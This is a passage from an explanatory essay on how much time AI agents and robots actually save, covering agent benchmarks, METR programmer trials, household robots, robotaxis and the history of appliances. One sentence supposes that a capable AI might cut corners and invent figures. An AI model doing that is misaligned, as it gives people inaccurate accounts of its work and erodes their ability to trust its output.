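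Several other tests also require the AI to find the relevant facts itself.

| Test | Work | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Projects of several weeks, with thousands of emails, chats and files | 3% of tasks fully solved |
| GDPx | Specialist assignments with an eight-hour limit | 12% overall, near zero in finance and law |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal assignments using several documents | 15% passed |
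| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 52.4% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about real spreadsheets and reports | 62.5% right on all five attempts |

The AA-Briefcase figure is for Claude Fable 5 and comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The results for legal work and business workflows, from Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, and the last one, from IBTimes UK, are all for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the scoring is strict. In the legal test, one invented citation reduces the score to zero, although a lawyer might correct it in five minutes. If the lawyer had to start again after every failure, an AI with a 15% success rate on an eight-hour assignment would save time only if drafting and checking together took less than 72 minutes.

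With better models, fewer checks end in failure, but each check may take as long as before, or longer. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that, according to The Decoder, a reader would catch only by piecing together several sources. Finding such an error can take nearly as long as doing the work.

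### Programmers who felt faster

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose a total of 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

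The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is now dated. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

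METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than it measured.

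Timing the work had also become harder. Some programmers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the programmer spends ten minutes on instructions and checking, the elapsed time is 50 minutes and the hands-on time is ten. AI looks far less useful if the programmer records the elapsed time rather than the hands-on time.

Most figures for time saved at work are still self-reported. OpenAI reports that the average business user of ChatGPT says it saves 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 12% of a full-time working day. In a METR survey from early 2026, cited by VibecodedThis in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. These people may well be right that AI helps, since today's tools are much better than those of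 early 2025. But the programmers in the first trial were just as sure that AI sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

### Perplexity's estimate of its own agent

A much larger study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), doesn't use surveys but still doesn't time anyone doing the work by hand. According to PPC Land, Jeremy Yang of Harvard University and three employees of Perplexity, an AI search company, compared Perplexity's agent, Computer, with its ordinary search assistant. People tend to send harder jobs to an agent, so the researchers looked for cases where the same user had sent almost exactly the same request to both. They found 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 users.

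By their estimate, the agent cut the average time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, making it 7.5 times as fast. For programming, the time fell from 596 minutes to 48, or 12.4 times as fast. The 36 minutes are based on how the agent was used, but the researchers had to estimate the 269. They assumed that someone with only the search assistant would do every other step by hand, and estimated how long each step would take, partly by asking a language model. If the agent took steps that a person would have skipped, this method would overestimate the person's time. The researchers still found a cost advantage after varying their assumptions by large amounts, so the whole saving is unlikely to be an artefact.

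They measured quality by what users did next. Users asked again, corrected the result or reported an error after 1.3% of requests to the agent and 2.9% of requests to the assistant. Someone who accepts a polished report with a wrong figure counts as satisfied, so this measure would miss the hard-to-spot errors that make checking slow. The users were also early adopters, many of them paying subscribers who probably knew which tasks suited an agent.

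Three of the four authors work for the company that sells the agent, and they compared it only with another of the company's products, so the exact figures warrant caution. Still, the ratio of 7.5 is close to the 8.5 measured by Wang and colleagues, who had no product to sell. Both ratios mostly describe how fast an agent produces a result, before anyone has checked that it is right.

### What a general AI would still need from people

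Any office worker can read a scanned bill or find a file in a folder, so by definition a general AI could too. It could also search 2,000 files for a missing fact far faster than a junior employee. Much of what holds agents back in these tests would therefore disappear. A general AI might still invent figures, though, because a system that is able to do a task properly can still cut corners, as people do.

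Searching faster doesn't help when the missing information is only in someone's head. Suppose a manager asks for a report on why a project went over budget. The AI can find every invoice, but it can't look up whether the manager wants to defend the spending or apologise for it, especially if the manager hasn't decided. It has to either ask and wait for an answer, as agents that book flights do, or guess and risk having to write another draft that needs checking again.

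Both GDPval and the study by Wang and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people, so their speed ratios apply to work that one person can finish alone. The ratios would be lower for a job that has to wait for a colleague to send figures or a director to approve a budget. If approval takes a day, a report that took the AI four minutes and one that took a person seven hours may both go out the next morning.

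People might spend less time checking an AI's work if it became reliable enough. Few people redo their accountant's sums, because the accountant has a record of getting them right and is answerable for mistakes. If experts came to trust an AI in the same way and spent ten minutes reviewing its work instead of 109, a GDPval task with a 37-minute draft would take 47 minutes and the speed ratio would be 8.6. If the draft took four and a half minutes, as GPT-5's did, the ratio would be about 28, so faster thinking would make a large difference to desk work, but only once people had stopped checking most of it.

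## Laundry, cleaning and driving

Robots still do most physical chores more slowly than people. Folding a shirt is a simple first example because it takes seconds, involves no waiting and has a result anyone can judge.

Robots used to be slow at folding laundry. MPR News' *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* describes how Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent years cutting his robot's time for one towel from 20 minutes to a minute and a half. In 2022 a team from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology set a record with SpeedFolding, a pair of robot arms guided by an overhead camera. It folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, compared with an average of three to six for earlier systems, and succeeded 93% of the time.

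By September 2026, a robot from the company XYZ could fold a garment in about 25 seconds with a 96% success rate, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). Allowing for retries, that is 26 seconds per folded garment, about four times as fast as the 2022 record.

XYZ's robot is between about 0.4 and 1.2 times as fast as a person, depending on what the person's time includes. A dry cleaning company quoted by MPR News estimates that an average load takes 20 minutes to fold. If the load has 40 items, that is 30 seconds each, including untangling the pile, pairing socks and stacking. Folding a T-shirt already in hand takes less, perhaps ten seconds. The 0.4 figure is the safer estimate unless the robot also sorts the pile.

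XYZ got much of its improvement by having the robot plan its next movement while still making the current one. Suppose each movement takes one second and planning it takes 0.8 seconds. Each step then takes 1.8 seconds if the robot plans first and then moves, but only one second if it does both at once. With this overlap, a faster model saves no more time, and the robot can only speed up by moving faster. XYZ also made the robot move faster, but cloth slips and robot arms vibrate more at higher speeds, so the robot moves quickly through open space and slows down to grasp or release the fabric.

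### Slow work over long hours

Most robots are further behind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, a speed ratio of 0.1 to 0.33. The table converts its estimates for household chores into speed ratios.

| Chore | Speed ratio |
|---|---|
| Loading a dishwasher, without small cutlery | 0.6 |
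| Folding napkins | 0.6 |
| Watering plants, with some spillage | 0.5 or more |
| Making a sandwich | 0.4 |
| Folding towels | 0.2 |
| Carrying a rubbish bag out of a building | 0.1 |
| Folding jeans | 0.1 or less |
| Folding an inside-out T-shirt | 0.05 |

The ratio for napkins may overstate the robot's speed relative to a person's. Dyna Robotics' machine folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person needs a minute per napkin, which is plausible only for an elaborate restaurant fold.

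Rivière and Denain argue that speed is not the main obstacle to using robots. A robot can work 20 hours a day, and one that does the chores while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having. They think a bigger problem is that most robots have shown their skills only with familiar objects in familiar rooms.

The argument about speed holds for some households and not others. Americans spend about an hour and a quarter per person per day on cooking, cleaning, laundry and washing up, so a household of two adults has about two and a half hours of work a day for a robot.

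| Robot's speed | Hours to do the couple's chores | Human hours of work done in 9 hours | Human hours of work done in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times slower | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 times slower | 12.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 times slower | 25 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

If the couple are out for nine hours, a robot that is three times slower than a person can finish before they get back. At five times slower, it would still be working in the evening, and at ten times slower, it would fall further behind every day. Battery life also limits long shifts. NEO, a home robot from 1X, runs for about four hours on a charge, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

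For a single chore, a slow robot can save nearly all of the owner's time. If a person folds a 40-item load of laundry in 20 minutes, a robot five times slower takes 100 minutes. But if the owner spends only one minute asking the robot to do it and another refolding two bad shirts, the chore takes two minutes of the owner's time instead of 20. The exceptions are chores with a deadline, such as ironing the shirt someone needs in ten minutes, and chores that can't be done slowly, such as frying an egg.

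### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot that can work long hours is useful only if it does the chore properly. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published tests of its humanoid robot in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had never collected data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that it completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's huge collection of videos of people completed about 9%.

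Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which were strict about quality but generous about time. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, and the four corners had to end up within an inch of each other. There was no partial credit, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. A person could pick up 15 toys in a minute or two, so the robot could have passed at about a tenth of that speed.

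If each attempt had the same 56% chance of success, the robot would get all three chores right on the first try on only 18% of days. But an average of 56% could mean that the robot always works in some homes and never in others. That would be less of a nuisance, because the owners would soon learn which chores to keep doing themselves.

Figure has also shown much faster robots. In its *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidied a bedroom in under two minutes, which included opening doors and hanging up clothes. However, Infobae reports that this earlier system depended on data from the places where the robots would work, so the demonstration doesn't show how quickly a robot could tidy an unfamiliar bedroom.

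Results on other tests are similar or worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a success rate of 12% on a set of simulated household tasks. The company Physical Intelligence attempted the "Robot Olympics", a set of hard chores such as unlocking a door with a key. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*.

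Progress is fast, though. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how robots met the challenge within months of its creation. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki predicted that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability in the real world by the end of 2026. XYZ's robot is close to that level when folding clothes, but Figure's results in unfamiliar homes are well short of it.

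### Robot cleaners for hire

San Francisco residents can already hire humanoid robots to clean their homes. Tau Robotics began taking bookings in August 2026 at $30 an hour, and had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). By November it had done a couple of hundred cleanings.

*MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how a reporter for the magazine booked a cleaning and found the robot thorough but slow. On the first visit it struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

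People still direct much of the robot's work. *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (Song, 2026) reports that in August, one trained operator controlled the robot throughout each visit. Tau told MIT Technology Review that the robot can now vacuum and mop by itself, but a person still has to perform the movements for making a bed or folding laundry while the robot copies them. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that people also mostly decide where it should vacuum. He expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

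A robot saves the householder as much hands-on time as a human cleaner would, but the total human work hardly changes if an operator spends an hour steering the robot for each hour of cleaning. Price is a more practical comparison. Human cleaners in San Francisco charge an average of $85 an hour, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. At $30 an hour, a robot is cheaper for the same amount of cleaning only if its speed ratio is above 0.35, which is just above the range that Rivière and Denain consider typical.

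Gatsby, a rival service, charges $150 per apartment and takes about three hours, with remote operators helping on harder tasks, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment*. Newsit also puts the average price of a standard clean by a person at about $150, which pays for about an hour and 45 minutes at $85 an hour. If the two jobs are comparable, Gatsby's robot has a speed ratio of about 0.6. This ratio is rough because the homes may differ in size and the robot's time includes human help.

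### What a better mind would change

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, a speed ratio of 1.11 against Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung explains why the same kind of machine has trouble with laundry. A running track is predictable, but a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve caught under something else, and it changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner. People feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip almost without noticing. Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to ironing.

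Better intelligence should therefore help robots fold much faster, since their motors are not what keeps them slow. At a trade show in January 2026, Dyna's machine often needed up to five tries to catch the corner of a garment, according to heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*. If a try takes four seconds, succeeding the first time would save up to 16 seconds per garment, more than half of XYZ's total. A more intelligent robot would also spend less time pausing to replan, and would recognise an inside-out T-shirt before starting to fold it.

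The largest general models are still too slow to control a robot's hand directly. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by the leader of an AI team at 1X, estimates that people decide where to move their hands and feet about ten times a second, while chatbots need half a second or more to begin a reply. Robot makers therefore use specialised models that turn camera images into movements. Anthropic tested general models as supervisors of such a system and found that newer models were better at recognising when a planned movement would fail. The specialised system did better without a supervisor on tasks it could already do, but the strongest supervisors helped with tasks it could not do alone.

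Remotely operated robots also give some evidence of how a human-level mind would perform in a robot's body. In October 2025 a journalist watched an employee of 1X steer the robot NEO with a virtual reality headset. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and almost fell over while closing the dishwasher. The operator knew how to fold a shirt, so the robot's slowness wasn't due to a lack of general knowledge.

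A general AI might be faster than the operator, who was controlling an unfamiliar body through cameras, probably with some delay and little sense of touch. An AI could practise with the same body for thousands of hours and share what it learned with every other robot of that model. But it would still be limited by the robot's hands. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that Physical Intelligence's robot failed at one event because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

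### Safe speeds and washing times

Even a robot with excellent hands would have to move carefully near people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, limits how hard a robot may hit each part of the body. For a brief blow to the chest, the limit is 280 newtons, about the weight of 29 kilograms. The specification treats the body as a spring, so the highest safe speed is

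v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of that part of the body, which is 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. The effective mass μ combines the robot's moving mass and the person's, according to 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. For a 5-kilogram robot arm and a 40-kilogram torso, μ is 4.4 kilograms and the limit is 0.84 metres a second, slower than an ordinary walk. With a 10-kilogram arm the limit falls to 0.63 metres a second, and in both cases the formula gives the same limit however fast the robot thinks.

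Faster thinking can still help indirectly, because the specification also allows a robot to move faster if it can reliably stop before it reaches anyone. A robot that sees and predicts people's movements well could keep up its speed until they came closer. In an empty house it could work at full speed, which is another reason for it to do the chores while the owner is out. Home robots come under a separate standard, ISO 13482, but a collision hurts just as much at home. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, warned CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look and may thrash around when they try to get up after a fall, and he would not want one anywhere near a baby.

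Household objects also limit how fast a task can be done. A robot can carry a full bowl of soup only as fast as it can without spilling, however strong its motors are. Pasta takes ten minutes to boil whoever cooks it. In the laundry example from the beginning, handling the clothes takes 14 of the 120 minutes and the machines run for 105. If a robot needs no time to decide but handles clothes five times more slowly, the load takes 175 minutes, for a speed ratio of 0.69. Even if its hands were infinitely fast, the ratio would be only 1.14, so a faster washing machine would save more time than a faster robot.

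### Robotaxis

Automation is much further along in driving than in housework. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's driverless taxis make about 450,000 trips a week, with remote staff who can step in. Rivière and Denain explain that moving around takes less precision than handling objects, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

Robotaxi passengers don't arrive much sooner than people who drive themselves, even though the car's AI can process information much faster than a driver. Suppose a commute has ten miles of motorway and two miles of city streets. At the speed limit of 60 miles an hour, the motorway takes ten minutes, and at 15 miles an hour in city traffic, the streets take eight. A robotaxi that obeys the limit takes 18 minutes, while a person who drives at 70 on the motorway takes 16.6. If the passenger also waits five minutes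 for the car and the driver spends three minutes parking, the robotaxi trip takes 23 minutes and the driver's takes 19.6, for a speed ratio of 0.85.

Access to faster roads matters more to journey times than faster thinking. Waymo only began taking paying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company said this could cut some journey times by as much as half. That saving doesn't depend on faster thinking, but it only removes a disadvantage, because human drivers could already use freeways.

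Faster reactions could in principle justify higher speeds. A car's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is how hard it brakes. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second needs about 14. With an instant reaction, a car could travel at 48 miles an hour and still stop within 33 metres. But the speed limit would still be 30, other cars would still be in the way, and any collision at full speed would involve 2.6 times as much energy. Companies can instead use the quicker reactions to avoid crashes.

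Waymo's driverless cars have so far had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo took part in both studies, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily.

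There is less evidence about deaths. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average human driving would cause fewer than one. Robotaxis would have to drive much farther to show whether they reduce deaths as much as injuries. Fast thinking also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a robotaxi never drives drunk, looks at a phone or gets impatient.

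The passenger's main gain is free time. In the commute above, hands-on time falls from 19.6 minutes to the minute or less it takes to order the car. Americans spend almost an hour a day travelling, so someone who drives for most of that could gain nearly as much time as they would if a robot did all their cooking, cleaning and laundry. This time is less flexible, because a passenger can read or sleep but can't cook dinner. Someone who already takes the bus or an ordinary taxi gains almost no free time, because someone else already drives them.

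## What people did with the time that machines saved

Household appliances have been in use for a century, so they are a good test of what people do with the time machines save. In 1890, only 24% of American homes had running water and none had central heating, according to Econlib (2003). The average household carried 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year, about 17 kilograms of coal and 93 kilograms of water a day. In 1900, 98% of households washed their clothes on a scrubboard. Pipes, boilers and electric motors later took over most of this work, but historians and economists disagree about who gained the time and what those people did with it.

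### Cleaner clothes, same hours

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that housewives gained very little time. According to a University of Houston essay on her work, homemakers still worked 50 to 60 hours a week, about as many as in the nineteenth century.

Cowan gives two main reasons: the machines mostly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, and standards of cleanliness rose. Kris Yotam's wiki summarises two of her examples. When families cooked over an open hearth, men chopped the wood and women prepared the meals. The stove did away with the men's share, but women still had to prepare the meals. The washing machine let people have clean clothes more often, so they came to expect them, and women did more laundry.

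Suppose a mother and daughter wash the family's clothes by hand once a week, and each spends four hours on it. A machine cuts the work per wash from eight hours to two. But the family now washes twice a week, and the daughter no longer helps because she is at school. The household's total falls from eight hours to four, but the mother still spends four hours a week on laundry.

The machine made each wash four times as fast, but it gave the mother no free time. She still benefits, because the family has twice as many clean clothes, the daughter gets an education, and loading a machine is easier on the back than scrubbing.

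### What the time diaries show

The economist Valerie Ramey estimated how much time Americans spent on such work in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). No national survey covers the early decades, so she started from small studies in which people kept daily diaries, and adjusted the results to better represent the country. She estimated that women of working age spent about six hours a week less on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005, while men spent 13 hours a week more in 2005 than in 1900.

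The timing partly supports Cowan. The University of Houston essay dates the big change in household equipment to between 1920 and 1960, but two thirds of the fall in women's housework hours came after 1965. If the time that appliances saved had simply become free time, most of the fall should have come earlier.

Ramey's 18-hour fall is consistent with Cowan's steady 50 to 60 hours because Cowan's figure is for homemakers and Ramey's is for all women aged 18 to 64. For example, if homemakers always do 50 hours of housework a week and women with jobs always do 25, the average for all women falls from 45 hours to 32.5 when the share with jobs rises from 20% to 70%.

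Home production is also a broad category that includes cooking, cleaning, shopping, managing the household and looking after family members, according to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008). A parent who spends half an hour less on dishes and half an hour more reading to a child therefore does the same amount of home production, though many parents would consider that a good use of the time a dishwasher saves.

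Averaged over the whole population, including children and retired people, time spent on home production rose slightly during the twentieth century. NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* adds that American workers' output per hour rose eightfold over the same period. Better technology doesn't reduce the hours people spend on housework by anything close to that factor.

### Did appliances send women out to work?

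Other economists think appliances did free women's time, and that women used it to take paid jobs. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) built a mathematical model in which each household decides whether to buy the new machines and whether the wife should take a job. In the model, as appliances get cheaper, running a home takes less labour and more wives go out to work. They conclude that the model helps explain why many more married women had jobs by the end of the twentieth century.

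A model like this shows that appliances could have had the effect, but not that they did. Ideas for India describes the rival explanation that social norms and the kinds of jobs available changed. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a woman who takes a job has less time for laundry and more money for a washing machine.

*The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (2010) tries to separate these explanations with American census records from 1960 and 1970. Because having a job may lead a woman to buy appliances, the paper uses an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a married woman owns an appliance but shouldn't otherwise affect whether she works. *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, by Cavalcanti and Tavares, instead compares countries where appliances became cheaper at different rates.

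Peru went through the same change more recently. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, show that the share of people in the labour force rose as imported appliances became cheaper. Nearly all of the increase was among women, whose participation has risen by about 23 percentage points since 1993, while men's has stayed near 90%. Here too, timing alone can't rule out changing norms as a cause.

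Greenwood's group and Cowan could both be right, because the group counts jobs and Cowan counts hours of housework. A woman who goes from 50 hours of housework a week to 25 hours plus a 40-hour job now works 65 hours. She has less leisure but earns her own wage, which may matter more to her. Appliances were probably one reason many women made that choice, but not the only one.

### The price of an hour

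Economists estimate the value of time from what people give up to save it. A driver who pays a $5 toll to arrive 20 minutes sooner values the time at at least $15 an hour. Governments use such values to decide whether a new road is worth building. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values an hour of local personal travel at half of median hourly household income, and business travel at the full cost of the worker's time, because the employer pays for it.

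The same method works for housework. For someone who earns $30 an hour, an hour of free time is worth $15. In the laundry example from the beginning, a load takes 15 minutes of hands-on time. If a robot cuts that to two minutes of asking and checking, it saves 13 minutes, worth $3.25. At three loads a week, the savings come to about 34 hours a year, or $507.

A robot that worked ten times faster but needed the same attention would still be worth $507, unless somebody was waiting for the clothes.

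A robot that did 90% of the cooking, cleaning, laundry and washing up would save far more. Americans spend about an hour and a quarter a day on these chores, so it would free about 410 hours a year per person. That time would be worth roughly $6,200 at the same rate, before subtracting the cost of the robot and any damage it caused.

Under this method, someone who earns $60 an hour appears to gain twice as much from a free evening as someone who earns $30, and a full-time carer has no wage to halve. Governments mostly avoid this by using one average value for everybody. The method also gives any 13 minutes the same value, though a parent might pay a lot for them just before the school run and nothing on a Sunday afternoon. And it exaggerates the gain from handing over tasks people enjoy, such as planning a holiday.

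### Does buying time make people happier?

Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Buying time promotes happiness*, surveyed more than 6,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, and found that people who paid others to do tasks they disliked were more satisfied with their lives. MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017) quotes Dunn as saying the difference was almost one point on a ten-point scale.

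People who can afford a cleaner may be happier for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends. Participants had to spend the money on something that saved time, such as a meal delivery or a cleaner, on one weekend and on an object, such as a polo shirt or a bottle of wine, on the other. Marsden's *UX Happiness Insights* gives the average scores for positive feelings as 4.00 after the time-saving purchase and 3.71 after buying an object, a difference of 8%.

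The experiment was small and measured feelings shortly after a single purchase. Emanuel Maidenberg, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked in the MPR News report whether the improvement would last. The experiment also compared free time only with shopping, so it doesn't show that free time is worth more than, say, paying off a debt.

Harvard Magazine reports that the 40 dollars was supposed to save one to two hours, so participants paid a fairly high price of 20 to 40 dollars per hour saved. By the half-wage rule, the purchase makes sense only for someone earning at least 40 to 80 dollars an hour. The rule probably undervalues time spent on hated chores, though the participants may instead have enjoyed something besides the time.

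Later studies found smaller effects or none. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age, gender, or income?* (2022), Lok and Dunn analysed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan, most of them living pay cheque to pay cheque. Those who bought time were happier than those who didn't by 0.10 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen buyer would be happier than a randomly chosen non-buyer about 53% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant within any single income bracket.

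The largest experiment, reported in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022), involved 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi, who did about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, another received the same value in cash, and a third received nothing. Whillans and West preregistered their predictions and expected the vouchers to save three to seven hours a week.

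The vouchers reduced the burden of housework. On a scale from −3 (decreased a lot) to 3 (increased a lot), women with vouchers rated the change at −2.27, compared with −0.67 for those with cash. But all three groups, including the women who received nothing, became happier and less stressed by similar amounts. The happiness data were 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if the treatment mattered.

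This study tested the idea behind the Vancouver experiment with much poorer participants and used cash as the comparison. Free time may bring more happiness in richer places. Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, in *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life*, gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries and asked how happy each purchase made them. Time-saving purchases made people happier in the richer countries than in the poorer ones. But only 34 people made such purchases, 71 in all, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

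Even people who would benefit seldom think of buying time. Popular Science's *You actually can buy happiness—by buying time* reports that when researchers asked 98 people how they would spend an unexpected 40 dollars, only 2% mentioned saving time. Guilt may be one reason. Whillans found in her 2017 doctoral thesis, *Exchanging cents for seconds*, that feeling guilty about delegating a chore can undermine the benefit. People might feel less guilty about having a robot clean the bathroom than about having another person do it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

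### Where the minutes saved by AI go

The best evidence on time saved by AI comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, such as teaching, accounting and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they report that workers saved an average of 25 minutes on the days they used a chatbot. Most used one only every third or fourth day, so the saving came to 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week.

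Very little of that hour became free time. In an updated version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same task, much as people with washing machines washed clothes more often. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

In official records, too, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and they could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. In the 2025 version of their paper, they estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain in productivity reached workers' pay. If a worker on $50,000 a year became 2.8% more productive, the gain would be worth $1,400, and the worker would receive $42 to $98 of it. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the few chatbot users who changed occupation than for other workers, but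 people who change jobs may be unusually ambitious anyway.

AI also made work for people who hadn't saved any time with it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported that chatbots had given them extra work, largely from dealing with students' use of AI. If a student gets an essay from a chatbot in a minute, the teacher may spend ten minutes checking who wrote it. Cowan described the same thing happening between members of a household.

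These workers used 2024 chatbots, which answered questions and drafted text. Agents that finish whole tasks could save much more time. There is less evidence about how people use that time, but a field study at an American technology company suggests that they fill it with more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, followed the company's roughly 200 employees from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed the office two days a week and held about 40 interviews.

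Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked, according to Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school. Some wrote code by hand while an AI wrote another version, or ran several agents at once. Others revived long-postponed tasks because an AI could do them in the background. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting.

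The study covers one company in an industry known for long hours, and it had no comparison group without AI. Its results may be compatible with the Danish finding that hours didn't change, because official records wouldn't include work like starting an AI agent from home in the evening. Some of the employees may also have enjoyed doing more. But in both studies, people mostly spent the time they saved at work on more work.

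### A forecast to check in 2031

Housework might turn out differently, because no employer assigns it. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time spent on 17 domestic tasks could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39% overall, 44% for housework and 28% for care of children and other relatives. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the ten-year period ends between September 2030 and June 2031.

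If the housework figure applied to the hour and a quarter that Americans spend on the main chores, automation could free 33 minutes a day, or about 200 hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about $3,000. The conversion is rough because the experts' average gives every task equal weight, however long people spend on it.

More than halfway through the forecast's ten years, household robots still often fail in unfamiliar homes or depend on human operators, though AI agents can already do some of the shopping and paperwork. Robots have improved fast enough that the forecast could still come true, but households would need reliable machines within about four years.

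Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked which tasks could be automated, but automating a task is easier than getting people to use the machine. Dishwashers have been on sale for decades, yet only 25% of Japanese households had one in 2014, compared with 41% of British households in 2011. They suggest that small homes may be one reason. A fair test in 2031 would therefore record both what the machines on sale can do and how much time households save.

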